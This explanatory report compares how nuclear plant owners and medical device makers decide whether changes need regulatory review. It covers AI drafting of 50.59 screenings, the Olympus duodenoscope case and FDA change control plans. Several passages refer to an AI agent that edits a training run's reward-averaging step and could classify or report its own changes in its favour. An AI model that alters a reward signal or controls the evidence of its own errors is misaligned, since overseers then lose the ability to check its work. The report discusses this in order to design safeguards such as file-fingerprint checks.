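The fullest public account is Fox's 2025 slide presentation *Automating 50.59s with AI*, which is on the NRC's website. Fox is co-founder and chief executive of Nuclearn, which sells AI software to nuclear plants, so the presentation's figures and judgments are a vendor's claims. Fox says that more than 65 reactors use Nuclearn's software, but doesn't say how many use it for 10 CFR 50.59.

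For every full evaluation, Fox counts about 10 screenings and 100 applicability checks, in which the owner decides whether the rule covers a change. These are probably rough orders of magnitude, since US plants average about 95 screenings per evaluation. By either ratio, most of the paperwork comes from the early steps, whose results the NRC rarely reads.

One applicability check takes the tool more than 20 steps and more than 80 calls to a language model. Screening and evaluation together need at least as many again. Fox divides the work this finely on the grounds that models do better on narrow questions than on a broad request such as "Perform 50.59 screening". One agent finds the relevant operating limits in the license, another searches the safety report, and a third assesses the technical reasoning. A fourth looks for oversights in the analysis, following the plant practice of having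 an independent engineer verify the work.

If each of 80 calls were right 99% of the time, and the errors were independent, all 80 would be right in only about 45% of checks. Some wrong answers would make no difference and the challenging agent would catch others, so the finished checks could be right much more often. Fox gives no error rate for the calls or the finished checks.

Fox nevertheless rates applicability checks and screenings as "deployable today". Evaluations are harder because they can require new engineering calculations and knowledge that experienced staff have never written down. Fox's slide lists "Maybe" as the answer to whether the tool's draft evaluations are rigorous enough. AI would therefore be used first for the steps that get the least outside review.

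In an example from NEI's guidelines, an owner wants to move its operators from 8-hour to 12-hour shifts. The guidelines list shift staffing among the administrative matters outside 10 CFR 50.59, so a drafter could easily stop at the applicability check, mistakenly. But operators walk around the plant in the middle of each shift, and longer shifts would stretch the gap between these rounds from 4 hours to 6. The safety report assumes that operators on their rounds will find a broken pipe within 4 hours, so the change needs a full evaluation.

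To notice this, the drafter has to connect a staffing proposal to an analysis of pipe breaks. The NRC's manual for inspectors warns that a word search of the safety report might miss indirect effects, where a change to one piece of equipment impairs another. Language models can also search by meaning, which should help, but something still has to prompt them to look in the right place.

### Two screening questions or four

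Fox uses an incident at Waterford 3, a reactor in Louisiana, to argue that a general-purpose model isn't good enough on its own. In June 2016 the plant skipped a scheduled test of its turbine valves because the regional grid operator had called for cautious operation. When Claude Opus 4.1, a leading model in 2025, was given this description and told to do a screening, it set out four questions: whether the activity adversely affected a design function of some equipment, whether it changed a procedure in a way that adversely affected how such a function is performed or controlled, whether it revised or replaced an evaluation method, and whether it involved a test or experiment that the safety report doesn't describe.

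Fox marked this as wrong, saying that the guidance has only two screening questions and that the model confused screening with applicability.

Section 4.2 of NEI 96-07 has two main questions. The first is whether the activity changes the facility or procedures as the safety report describes them, and the second concerns tests and experiments. But the guidelines divide the first question into parts on the facility, procedures and evaluation methods. With tests and experiments, that makes four topics, which match the model's four questions in order. This layout comes from the February 2000 draft, but NEI's *Supplemental Guidance for Application of 10 CFR 50.59 to Digital Modifications* (2020), which follows the structure of the main guidelines, has the same headings.

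The model's draft therefore seems to cover the right questions, divided more finely, and all four belong to screening in NEI's layout. An owner whose form has two boxes could still reasonably reject the draft for its format.

The answers matter much more. In an example from NEI's guidelines, a safety report describes how often a plant tests its backup batteries, and departing from that schedule requires an evaluation because it could make the batteries less reliable. Whether the same reasoning applies to the skipped valve test depends on what Waterford's safety report says about the test and whether the accident analyses rely on the valves. Fox's criticism doesn't address this.

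A grader who counted the questions would fail the draft, but one who compared their content with the guidelines would probably pass that part of it. The result depends partly on the grader, as it did in the ABAQUS dispute at San Onofre.

### Tests at Idaho National Laboratory

Researchers at Idaho National Laboratory, a US Department of Energy (DOE) lab, have tested language models on plant licensing and safety documents, though not on screenings. In *AI for Interpreting Nuclear Power Plant Documents for Power Uprates*, Mapes, Giraud and colleagues (2025) studied preparing applications for the license amendment a reactor needs to run at higher power. They used retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of documents for relevant passages and gives them to the model along with the question.

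The collection held 20 documents, totaling 6,662 pages, for the Farley plant in Alabama. It included the plant's safety report and some generic reference material for plants of its design. A small Microsoft model correctly answered an opening question that the researchers had taken almost word for word from one document. The researchers then used facts from Farley's real application to demonstrate five kinds of failure.

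| Failure | What happened | How a reader could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong document | The model gave the containment building's design pressure as 55 psi, from the generic material. Farley's own figure is 54. | By checking that the source applies to Farley |
| Misread source | The model correctly answered 54 psi but cited a table that doesn't contain the figure. | By looking up the table |
| No source | The search found nothing relevant, so the model answered from what it had learned in training. The answer was right. | By asking for the page |
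| Invention | The model expanded MSLB, which stands for main steam line break, as "Minor Stationary Leak". | Any plant engineer would see it |
| Refusal | The model said it didn't know what MSLB meant, although the safety report contains the term. | At once |

Using the wrong document would be the most dangerous of these errors in a screening. If a change raised the calculated peak pressure to 54.5 psi, the pressure would be within the generic limit but over Farley's.

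The researchers worded some questions to bring out a failure, so the test doesn't show how often each kind of failure occurs. The expert who reviewed the outputs concluded that a language model can produce technical information needed for these applications "in certain instances". Mapes and colleagues advised caution about automating the work.

A follow-up report, *The Use of Artificial Intelligence to Interpret Technical Specifications* (Mapes, Al Rashdan and colleagues, 2025), found that the strongest models reached accuracies as high as 100% but gave wrong answers when the researchers slightly changed the prompt. None of the less advanced models scored above 60% on 450 questions that software generated from an application.

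This sensitivity to wording matters because the engineer proposing the change also writes the prompt. If the first draft finds that the change needs an evaluation, the engineer can reword the prompt, try again, and file only the draft that screens the change out. The engineer may sincerely see this as fixing a bad prompt. An inspector could discover it only if the owner kept every draft.

Newer models make fewer factual mistakes. In *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis*, Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues (2026) used a Microsoft tool running GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to write a safety chapter for a hypothetical gas-cooled reactor. They also gave the prompt for one section to GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and scored all three versions out of five on four criteria. The Microsoft tool averaged 2.5, GPT-5.2 averaged 3.3 and Claude scored 5 on all four. The source document limited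 leakage from the containment building to 5,500 cubic centimeters per second. The Microsoft tool wrote 10,500, while the two newer models gave the right number.

GPT-5.2 got full marks for factual correctness even though its section never mentioned the reactor protection system, which shuts the reactor down when something goes wrong. The researchers noted the omission under a different criterion. In a screening, an omission like that could change the result.

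The Microsoft tool's settings also affected what it left out. When the researchers set it to use only the most closely matching passages, for example, its description of the buildings no longer included the wind and snow loads.

Nuclear safety analysts who reviewed the whole chapter found that it included systems this reactor doesn't rely on, such as emergency core cooling, and leftover conversation between the tool's agents. They still considered it an acceptable first draft and estimated that it would save about half the writing time, though nobody timed the work. Sinha Roy and colleagues acknowledged that no objective standard exists for grading AI-written nuclear documents.

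### The arguments over using these tools

Supporters point mainly to speed. According to Nuclear News' *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026), a tool from the company Everstar drafted a 208-page chapter of a license application in about a day, work the DOE said would normally take a team four to six weeks. An expert reviewer thought the result was about what one would expect of a first draft.

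The DOE also said the tool was good at finding missing or inconsistent information across documents, which may be more valuable for screenings than speed. Software could check every screening against the safety report, which would have exposed the 14 unlisted methods at San Onofre. A false alarm would take up a few minutes of an engineer's time, and a miss would leave the owner no worse off as long as the engineers kept looking for themselves.

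However, the DOE acknowledged that the tool had trouble distinguishing safety limits from operating ranges, and many screenings depend on that distinction. If the tool mistook the backup pump's 60-second limit for a routine operating figure, its draft could describe 65 seconds as only a small departure from normal.

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, wants the federal government to prohibit such uses. Its *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process* argues that generative AI often gives inaccurate answers, invents facts and overgeneralizes scientific conclusions, and that even tiny errors could lead to catastrophe. This part of the argument is weakened because the paper relies on studies from 2024 and 2025 and doesn't compare AI's mistakes with those of engineers.

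Its point about responsibility is stronger. Nuclear licensing requires operators to show that they will control the risks and to take responsibility for doing so. An engineer who signs a screening without working through the reasons may be unable to defend it to an inspector two years later, even if the software was accurate. The proposed ban might not apply to screenings, though, because a screening is not part of a permit application.

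### AI on the regulator's side

The NRC delivered its first internal AI tool, SimplifAI, in 2025. *Use of Artificial Intelligence for Power Uprate Reviews*, by NRC branch chief Nakanishi, describes how NRC staff use it on applications to raise a reactor's power, which can involve about 120 technical areas. One prompt tells SimplifAI to draft a classification by sorting each technical section of an application into one of three bins, using NRC guidance on matching the depth of a review to the subject, and to explain each choice. Nakanishi says that the tool supports professional judgment without replacing it and that a person must always stay involved.

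Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, warns that reviewers who routinely see AI output before forming their own view may take the lack of a warning as evidence that nothing is wrong. Stein, who directs nuclear energy innovation at the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank, attributes this to automation bias, the well-documented tendency to rely too much on automated systems.

Software used by owners and the NRC could also miss the same harmful effects. If an owner's software missed 10 and the NRC's independently missed one effect in ten, the NRC's would overlook about one of those 10. If both programs failed on the same kinds of effect, it could overlook all 10. Nobody has shown that this happens, and Nuclearn says it trains its own models. But both sides work from the same safety report, and both programs could easily miss an effect that appears only in a drawing, or nowhere in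 the report.

### No published measure of agreement

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a study measuring how often AI-drafted screenings agree with those of human engineers. In the nearest study, *From Checklists to Chatbots* (Hildebrandt and Arigi, 2025), Claude Opus 4.1 analyzed how operators might err during a steam generator tube rupture, and two experts in the method independently reviewed the analysis. That tests whether experts accept a finished draft, which is easier than testing whether they would have reached the same result without seeing it.

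An agreement rate would also be misleading. Only about one screening in 95 leads to an evaluation, so a program that screened out every change would agree with the engineers about 99% of the time. A useful test would count wrongly screened-out changes separately, using past changes that several experts had classified without seeing the AI's answer. Even experts may struggle to classify those changes, as the NRC did with San Onofre's unlisted methods.

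## How medical device makers decide whether a change needs clearance, and the Olympus duodenoscope

Medical device makers in the United States also screen their own changes, but they tell their regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), less about the results than nuclear plant owners tell the NRC. Most moderate-risk devices reach the market through 510(k) clearance. The maker notifies the FDA before selling the device, and the FDA clears it if it is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, meaning roughly that it has the same purpose and is as safe and effective.

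### The test for a changed device

Makers keep changing a device after the FDA clears it, because suppliers drop materials and engineers find improvements. Under 21 CFR 807.81(a)(3), a maker must notify the FDA again before selling a device that it has changed significantly in design, components, method of manufacture or intended use. A change is significant if it "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device", or if it is a major change in the device's intended use.

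Because of the word "could", the test applies even when the maker doesn't expect any harm. "Significantly" is harder to define. In *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change to an Existing Device* (2017), the FDA acknowledges that the agency and manufacturers sometimes interpret "major" and "significant" differently.

The test covers both beneficial and adverse effects, whereas nuclear screening counts only adverse ones. In the FDA's view, a change intended to significantly improve a device's safety or effectiveness probably needs a new clearance. The agent in the fine-tuning example may have dropped the lowest score to make the grading more accurate. Under a test like the FDA's, that purpose would have been a reason to send the run to a reviewer.

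The 2017 guidance is still current. The FDA has added a cover note about the quality-management rules that took effect in February 2026, but has not changed the decision steps. The steps are recommendations, so a maker may use another method if it complies with the regulation.

Suppose a company sterilizes its surgical clamps with steam before packing them, but the heat sometimes cracks the plastic handles, so it wants to switch to a low-temperature gas. The company first considers the purpose of the change. A longer-lasting handle probably isn't a significant gain in safety or effectiveness, so the purpose doesn't settle whether the change needs clearance. The company then works through the relevant FDA flowchart. There are separate charts for labeling, materials, technology and performance, and diagnostic tests on samples such as blood. Sterilization comes under technology. The company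 must also look for unintended consequences. If the gas could soften a rubber pad and weaken the clamp's grip, the company has to answer the questions about performance as well.

Next, in a risk-based assessment, the company identifies any new risks and any changes to existing ones, considering how likely and how severe each harm is. The law firm Arnall Golden Gregory notes in its summary, *FDA Issues Guidance on Submitting 510(k)s for Changes to Existing Devices*, that a new submission is likely if the assessment finds any new risk or a significant change to an existing one. Gas residue that could irritate a patient's tissue would be a new risk. If the company finds no such risk or change, it uses routine testing to confirm that it doesn't need a new submission. If a clamp failed those tests, the company would have to reconsider.

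A maker could also try to present a large change as several small ones. The FDA addressed this in its 1997 guidance by telling makers to compare a changed device with the version the agency last cleared, and to add up the changes since then. For example, the FDA might clear an infusion pump that delivers a drug to within 5% of the set dose. If the maker then switches to cheaper valves three times, and the error grows to 6%, 7% and 8%, each switch adds only one percentage point, but the maker has to compare the 8% error with the original 5%. The developer in the fine-tuning example would need a similar rule for its four runs at 0.3% of compute.

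Software changes have their own guidance, which relies more heavily on risk assessment. In *Is a new 510(k) required for a modification to the device?*, the FDA gives examples of software changes that may need clearance, such as one that introduces a risk of significant harm or alters a safeguard against it. The agency also notes that software changes are design changes even when makers call them bug fixes, hot patches or tweaks. A company that changes hardware and software together has to assess the changes under both sets of guidance, and it probably has to make a submission if either assessment calls for one.

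When a change needs clearance, the maker has to file a new submission rather than amend the old clearance. A shorter kind of submission may be available if the intended use and basic technology stay the same. The FDA can also authorize some planned changes in advance.

### The letter to file

A maker that decides against a new submission keeps a written record of its reasons, which the industry calls a letter to file. The company doesn't have to tell the FDA about the decision, but it has to show its records to an FDA investigator who asks for them.

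The maker also does not send the FDA anything like the summaries that plant owners send the NRC. The maker can complete a full risk assessment and testing without the FDA hearing of the change.

The FDA defends the arrangement by saying that its quality rules apply whether or not a change needs clearance. Makers must review, approve and document design changes, and have a process to show that the finished device meets its specifications. For many changes, such as a new supplier of screws, that is probably enough. But the company does all this checking itself. If the check is poor, the letter to file will repeat its conclusions, much as Edison's screening at San Onofre took faulty flow calculations as given.

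### Olympus seals a channel

A duodenoscope is a flexible, lighted tube that a doctor passes down a patient's throat into the small intestine to treat the bile and pancreatic ducts, for example by draining fluid that a tumor or gallstone has blocked. A moving part at its tip, the elevator, steers instruments into the duct. A wire in a narrow channel moves the elevator, and body fluids could get into that channel. The Japanese company Olympus made about 85% of the duodenoscopes used in the United States. It sealed the channel in a new model, the TJF-Q180V, which it began selling in 2010 without asking the FDA for a new clearance.

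Olympus maintained that FDA policy did not require clearance for the modification, according to Medical Product Outsourcing's *FDA Claims Olympus Failed to Obtain Clearance for Scopes Linked to Superbug* (2015). Any written reasons for that decision stayed with the company. Olympus could have pointed out that the scope had the same purpose and worked in much the same way as before, with one small channel now closed. But CNN reported in 2015 that Olympus had sealed the channel in the hope of making it more resistant to infection. To decide that the change needed no clearance, Olympus had to believe that the seal could not significantly affect safety, even though safety was the reason for adding it. The Code of Federal Regulations (2010) already contained this test, so Olympus could not have relied on a looser rule. Its best argument would have been that it expected only a slight benefit.

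The seal meant to keep fluids out of the channel also keeps out brushes and disinfectant, so anything that leaks past it is difficult to remove. Newmarker's *Dangerous Scopes Needlessly Injured Hundreds* reproduces photographs from a 2012 investigation in the Netherlands that show a worn seal and a heavy coating of brown scale in one of these scopes. A careful assessment of unintended consequences would have considered what happens when the seal leaks.

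Fujifilm, another maker of duodenoscopes, had also decided that its clearance for an older model covered a newer one, the ED-530XT. In August 2015 the FDA told Fujifilm that the two models had "significant differences" and that the newer one needed its own submission (Healio, 2015). The FDA had therefore rejected the decisions of two of the three companies selling duodenoscopes in the United States. The test may have been too vague to guide them, or both may have had the same reason to interpret it in their own favor.

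### How the missing clearance came to light

The FDA did not notice that Olympus had skipped clearance until late 2013 or early 2014. "Why didn't we notice it? I don't know," Karen Riley, an FDA official, told CNN. Democratic staff of the Senate health committee later found that the FDA took nearly 18 months to issue a safety warning after learning of infections from duodenoscopes. It issued the warning in early 2015, so it must have learned of the infections in the second half of 2013. The timing suggests that they prompted the agency to look into clearance.

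The FDA could have looked earlier by comparing the models on sale with its list of clearances. Investigators could then have asked the makers of any unlisted models for their letters to file. A missing listing would not have proved a violation, because companies can legally sell many changed models under an older clearance.

According to the Observer-Reporter's *Maker of device in superbug outbreak lacked FDA clearance*, the FDA told Olympus in March 2014 that it had to apply for clearance, and Olympus did so that autumn. Most of the public heard about the missing clearance only in March 2015, after an outbreak at a UCLA hospital in Los Angeles. Seven patients had caught CRE, a group of bacteria that resist some of the strongest antibiotics, and two died. Hospital officials believed two duodenoscopes had spread the bacteria even though staff had followed the disinfection guidelines. The hospital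 offered tests to 179 other patients.

### Why the FDA left the scope on the market

A company cannot legally sell a changed device that needs clearance until the FDA clears it. But the FDA let Olympus keep selling the TJF-Q180V while it reviewed the application. In *Updated Information for Healthcare Providers Regarding Duodenoscopes* (2015), the agency explained that US doctors performed about 500,000 of these procedures a year and that hospitals might not have enough scopes without this model. Riley said the procedures could save lives and the risk of infection was very low.

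Steven Nissen, a Cleveland Clinic cardiologist who had testified to Congress about device safety, asked whether anyone could imagine a prescription drug reaching the market without approval. Diana Zuckerman, a device safety expert, thought the FDA should penalize Olympus.

The FDA's decision was reasonable given the likely shortage, but a shortage was likely partly because the agency found out so late. In 2010 it could have held the new model back while hospitals kept using the scopes they had. By 2015 hospitals depended on the new model, and withdrawing it could have harmed more patients than leaving it in use.

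The review took 438 days, much longer than usual. The FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2016) shows that the agency received the application on November 3, 2014 and cleared the scope on January 15, 2016. By then Olympus had redesigned the elevator mechanism. On the day of the clearance, Olympus (2016) wrote to hospitals to arrange replacement of the part and told them to keep using their scopes until then. It also issued new manuals with instructions for inspecting the scope before and after each procedure.

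The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Evis Exera II Duodenovideoscope Olympus TJFQ180V* (2016) covered 4,436 scopes. The FDA listed the cause as "No Marketing Application", which refers to the missing clearance but does not explain why the scopes were so hard to clean.

### The Senate report and a separate fine

*Preventable Tragedies*, a January 2016 report by the Senate committee's Democratic staff, linked closed-channel duodenoscopes to at least 25 incidents of antibiotic-resistant infection that sickened at least 250 patients worldwide between 2012 and spring 2015. The true figures are probably higher, because the reported outbreaks were mostly at large research hospitals, which are better at identifying resistant bacteria. The House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's *FDA Document Suggests Higher Number of Duodenoscope Incidents Than Previously Reported* (2016) added evidence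 for this from the FDA's own records.

The Senate staff also found that by early 2013 Olympus knew of two independent laboratory reports showing that the closed-channel model could harbor and spread bacteria even after cleaning according to the company's instructions. Olympus never told the FDA about these findings. It issued safety advice in Europe in 2013 but did not warn US hospitals until February 2015.

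Olympus later pleaded guilty to three counts of distributing misbranded devices, and the court fined it $80 million and ordered it to forfeit $5 million more. *Statement from Jeff Shuren, M.D., J.D., Director of the Center for Devices* describes the case as concerning Olympus's failure to file adequate reports about infections in Europe in 2012 and 2013. The case did not concern the decision to sell the scope without a new clearance, so the fine is not evidence of whether Olympus classified its change correctly.

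The missing reports made it harder to discover that clearance was missing. If a company wrongly decides that a change needs no clearance, the FDA relies largely on reports of harm to discover the mistake, and the company files many of those reports itself. An AI agent that wrote the screening analysis for a training run and also reported on how the resulting model behaved would have similar control over the evidence of its own mistakes.

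### Whether a review would have prevented the infections

The missing clearance may not explain the infections, because the FDA had reviewed at least one comparable scope, the ED-3490TK from Pentax, the third maker. Pentax applied for clearance in September 2009, and FDA (2009) records show that the agency granted it on December 2, after 90 days. If the review protected patients, that scope should have been safer than the ones the agency had not reviewed.

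The evidence suggests it had much the same problem. In March 2015 the FDA said infections had followed procedures with duodenoscopes from all three makers, and that it had no evidence linking the infections to the lack of a clearance. That August it sent warning letters to Pentax and Fujifilm, saying they had failed to validate their cleaning instructions. The Senate staff concluded that none of the three makers had adequately tested whether hospitals could clean the scopes reliably in practice. In February 2018 the FDA cleared changes to the ED-3490TK to make it easier to clean and disinfect, and Pentax recalled the scopes already in use.

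This comparison has weaknesses. The FDA's statement about infections named the makers but not the models, so some of the Pentax infections may have come from other scopes. Pentax's clearance record was also in question, because Healio reported that the FDA had sent it a letter similar to Fujifilm's about two Pentax models.

The number of outbreaks doesn't show the effect of skipping clearance either. If every maker's scopes were equally risky and Olympus had the same market share elsewhere as in the United States, it would account for about 21 of the 25 incidents. Measuring the effect would require infection rates per procedure for each model, which are hard to obtain because outbreaks are undercounted.

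Other findings suggest that these scopes share a weakness. In May 2015 an FDA advisory panel agreed unanimously that duodenoscopes cleaned as recommended did not provide reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, according to The Hospitalist's *FDA panel says duodenoscope reprocessing needs to be improved*. After the FDA cleared Olympus's redesign, tests on scopes from all three makers still found bacteria more often associated with disease in up to 3% of properly collected samples. Shuren said that following the cleaning instructions was not enough to prevent every infection. But reports of patient infections fell by 62% from their 2015 peak of 250 a year, and he hoped that better cleaning in hospitals was the reason. By 2022 the FDA was encouraging hospitals to switch to fully or partly disposable scopes.

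A review could still have helped if the FDA had demanded the right test. By March 2015 it was asking all three companies to prove that cleaning removed 99.9999% of microbes from their scopes, and CNN reported that the companies had twice submitted data that failed to do so. If the FDA had required the same proof in 2010, it would probably have found the problem before Olympus sold any TJF-Q180Vs. This supports testing whether hospitals can clean a scope more than it supports requiring clearance.

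The FDA probably would not have insisted. When it reviewed the redesigned Olympus scope in 2014 and 2015, it already knew from the outbreaks what to look for, just as the NRC researcher modeled the flow at San Onofre after the tubes had failed. A reviewer in 2010 would have compared a sealed channel with an open one and could easily have taken the seal for an improvement. The FDA had cleared the Pentax scope only months earlier.

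## Change plans that the FDA authorizes in advance

After designing its sealed channel, Olympus judged whether the change needed a new submission, using a test written for every 510(k) device. With a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), the manufacturer describes in advance the changes it expects to make and the tests each one must pass, and the FDA reviews the plan together with the device. Once the agency authorizes both, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without the new submissions they would ordinarily need.

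Congress wrote these plans into law in 2022, though the FDA had accepted some earlier, according to Al-Faruque (2026) in *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*. The law covers every kind of device, but the plans suit AI software especially well because makers improve it by retraining it on new data. The current guidance for AI devices is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025). It keeps the three-part plan of the December 2024 version, which has the same title (FDA, 2024). It also includes a decision flowchart and example scenarios (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

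### The three parts of a plan

The description of modifications lists the planned changes. In its 2024 text, the FDA recommends including only a few changes, each specific enough to test. All of them must stay within the device's intended use. "Improve the model" would be too vague, but "retrain the model on more data from the same sensors to reduce false alarms" could qualify. The maker also states how often it expects to update the device and whether a person or the software will implement the updates. The FDA will consider plans for software that updates itself, and suggests that makers limit what the automatic updates can do. In practice, makers generally lock AI devices once they are on the market, according to *AEGIS*, a proposal for governing medical AI that adapts over time.

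The modification protocol describes how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update. It includes acceptance criteria, the results a changed device must achieve, which are set before the device is changed. If an update misses them and the maker can't resolve the failure, the maker records the failure and drops the update. But the maker may test again if it traces the failure to something unrelated to the plan. The maker decides this itself, and it has a reason to look for a fault in the test when the result is disappointing.

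The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, and their combined effect. The FDA also wants the maker to test each new version against both the original device and the version before it. That should catch slow drift like that in the infusion pump example.

### Who decides that an update fits

The manufacturer decides whether an update is consistent with the plan, following steps that FDA staff explained in a January 2025 webinar, *Final Guidance* (2025). An update is consistent if the plan describes it and the manufacturer has followed the protocol's methods and met its performance criteria. The manufacturer then records the update and its analysis in its quality system (the internal procedures and records that FDA investigators can inspect) and releases the update.

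If the plan doesn't describe the change, the maker goes back to the ordinary 510(k) decision, which can still end in a letter to file. If the plan describes the change but the maker departed from the protocol, the FDA expects a new submission in most cases, because plans cover only changes that would otherwise need one. Departing from a plan generally makes the device legally "adulterated and misbranded", and the agency can seize it or seek an injunction. A maker that is unsure can ask FDA reviewers whether a change fits the plan.

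The FDA doesn't check each update before release. When the maker next submits the device for another reason, it should summarize the updates made under the plan, but the agency doesn't intend to review their adequacy again. The FDA recommends that makers describe each update and the device's current performance in the labeling, so users may learn more than they would from a letter to file, which stays inside the company.

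### A patient monitor, inside the plan and outside it

One of the guidance's hypothetical devices is intensive-care software that analyzes signals such as heart rhythm and blood pressure and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. Its plan lets the maker retrain the model to reduce false alarms. The retrained model must have a significantly lower false alarm rate, and its sensitivity (the share of real episodes it catches) must stay within a set margin of the original device's.

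The FDA leaves the numbers blank, so suppose the margin is 3 percentage points and the maker runs both versions on 1,000 recorded episodes. The original catches 900 and the retrained version 892. They disagree on only 20 episodes (14 caught only by the original and 6 only by the retrained version), so the true loss of sensitivity is probably no more than about 1.7 points. False alarms fall from six per patient per day to four. The update meets both criteria, and the maker can release it without a new submission. With only 100 episodes, the test could easily fail to rule out a loss of more than 3 points after a similar drop, and the update would then fail.

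In the guidance's second scenario, the maker finds that a retrained model can also predict instability before it begins, and wants to add this to the device's stated uses. The plan contains no method for testing predictions, so the maker needs a new submission. An update could meet the plan's numerical criteria and still have gained an ability that nobody had planned for or tested, because the criteria measure only false alarms and missed episodes.

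Another hypothetical device recommends ventilator settings. Its plan does cover the retraining, but the maker has to use a different reference standard, which is the method of establishing the right answers used to score the software. The FDA requires a new submission. This is sensible because a score under the new standard may not be comparable with the threshold the agency agreed to.

### The fine-tuning approval written as a plan

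The developer in the fine-tuning example could rewrite its standing approval in the same style, with conditions that rely on file fingerprints. A fingerprint is a short code computed from a file's contents, and it changes if anyone alters the file.

| Original condition | Condition in the plan | What still needs judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1% of the original compute | All runs since the last review together use under 1%, according to the computing cluster's logs | When a review should reset the total |
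| Approved data sources only | Every training file matches a fingerprint on the approved list | Whether the approved data suits this run's purpose |
| Reward signal unchanged | Every code file used to turn a model's answer into its final score matches its approved fingerprint | Whether the list of files is complete |
| None | On 2,000 test questions kept out of training, the share of answers with invented references rises by no more than 0.5 points | Whether these questions would reveal other kinds of harm |

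The agent's edit to the averaging step would now stop the run however the agent classified it, because the program compares files and doesn't use the agent's description. The program would over-classify some changes, since correcting a typo in a comment would also stop the run.

The fingerprints protect only the files on the list. If the averaging happens in a script that the plan's author considered data tidying and left off the list, the edit goes through as before. Someone still has to decide what "reward signal" covers, but they now decide while writing the list, when no particular run is waiting to start, and the approver can question the decision. If an AI agent drafts the list, the approver has to look for missing files, which is harder than checking the ones listed.

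For the test in the last row, people would need to check the references. If the developer used the grader from training, it would miss the same invented references, and the run could pass while the model got worse.

### What agreement in advance changes

With a letter to file, a company judges a change it has already designed against general words such as "significantly". In October 2022, for example, Nihon Kohden Digital Health Solutions added a function for silencing alarms to a patient monitor. One question in the FDA's flowchart is whether a change affects how the device is controlled, and the company answered no. After an inspection in February 2026, the FDA disagreed and sent a warning letter, which the consultancy Innolitics analyzed in *A note too far* (2026). Under a change plan, the company would have had to propose the function and tests for it beforehand, and the FDA could have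 objected before any hospital had it.

A plan also stops a maker from choosing a threshold to suit a result it has already seen. The maker can still propose a generous threshold at the start, and the FDA has to notice. An update to Fibresolve shows how much this matters. Fibresolve is software that reads chest CT scans to help diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. The FDA authorized it with a change plan in 2024. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes the second version, which added another image model and three inputs: the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity, the amount of air they can breathe out after a full breath.

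The update had to show sensitivity above 30% and specificity (the share of patients without the disease whom the software correctly rules out) above 80%. It also had to show that neither had fallen by 10 percentage points or more from the first version. In a test on 300 patients, the new version identified 37 of the 83 who had the disease, compared with 34 for the old one, and specificity rose from 86.6% to 88.0%. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues found both gains too small to distinguish from chance.

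The estimated range for the change in sensitivity ran from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 9.1. If the two versions had swapped results, the range would have run from a loss of 9.1 points to a gain of 1.2, still inside the 10-point margin. An update that caught three fewer patients would therefore have passed the same test. The margin may be reasonable for a test this small, but it allows an update to be somewhat worse than the version it replaces, and the losses from several updates in a row could add up to more than 10 points unless the maker also compares each one with the original.

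### Who runs the tests

Fibresolve's developers tested the update themselves, on the same 300 patients whose results had supported the original authorization. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues report that none of these patients were in the training data. Reusing a test set can still bias the results, because developers learn something each time about which models do well on it. A maker that tried ten versions and reported the best could pass partly by luck. The FDA asks makers who plan to reuse test data how they will prevent this. Nothing suggests that it happened with Fibresolve, but outsiders can't rule it out because the full model design and training procedure are proprietary.

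The FDA may have trouble detecting that an update performs worse in use than its maker reported. According to *AEGIS*, the agency's adverse event database can't capture gradual deterioration because makers don't have to report it. If an updated model misses slightly more cases each month, there may be no single incident for a hospital to report.

The FDA can require device makers to include performance requirements in their plans and to send notifications if a device does not work as intended. It also expects them to monitor devices after updates, but outsiders can rarely see how they will do so. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, a review of FDA records through April 2026, found that the public summaries of 34 radiology AI devices included no plans for continuous performance monitoring and no thresholds at which falling performance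 would lead to retraining.

### How many plans the FDA has authorized

Published counts of these plans disagree. Dabek and colleagues at Washington University found plans for 43 of the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorized from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%, as Eglovitch (2026) reported in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. But *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* counted 28 plans among 168 devices for 2024, and Innolitics counted 30 among 295 for 2025, a total of 58 for those two years. Poor records may explain part of the difference, since the radiology review found that the FDA's database and the devices' own summaries conflicted for 9 of its 34 devices.

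By any of these counts, most makers of AI devices don't use plans. According to Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026), 12 of the 86 AI devices newly authorized in the second quarter of 2026 had records that referred to one. The radiology review found 170 devices with plans across all medical fields, apparently including many without AI. More devices may have plans in the future, because FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* lists a final guidance on plans for every type of device.

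No public dispute has come to light over whether an update fit its plan. The closest case is a petition to exempt computer-aided detection software from 510(k) review, which the FDA denied. This software marks suspicious areas on medical scans. Innolitics used AI to classify all 3,612 warning letters in the FDA's online database as of July 2026 and found 64 in which the agency rejected a company's decision that a change needed no new submission. None of the 64 involved a retrained AI model. Only three of the 3,612 letters explicitly concerned AI, and all three were about products the FDA had never cleared.

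This is weak evidence that makers are applying their plans correctly. Inspectors can raise objections that companies resolve without a public letter, and many of the plans are new. In the radiology review, 22 of the 34 AI devices with plans were cleared in 2025. Nihon Kohden's alarm function was in use for more than three years before an inspector examined the decision. At that pace, the FDA might not inspect an update made in mid-2025 until late 2028.

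## How AI developers decide which model changes need a new safety assessment

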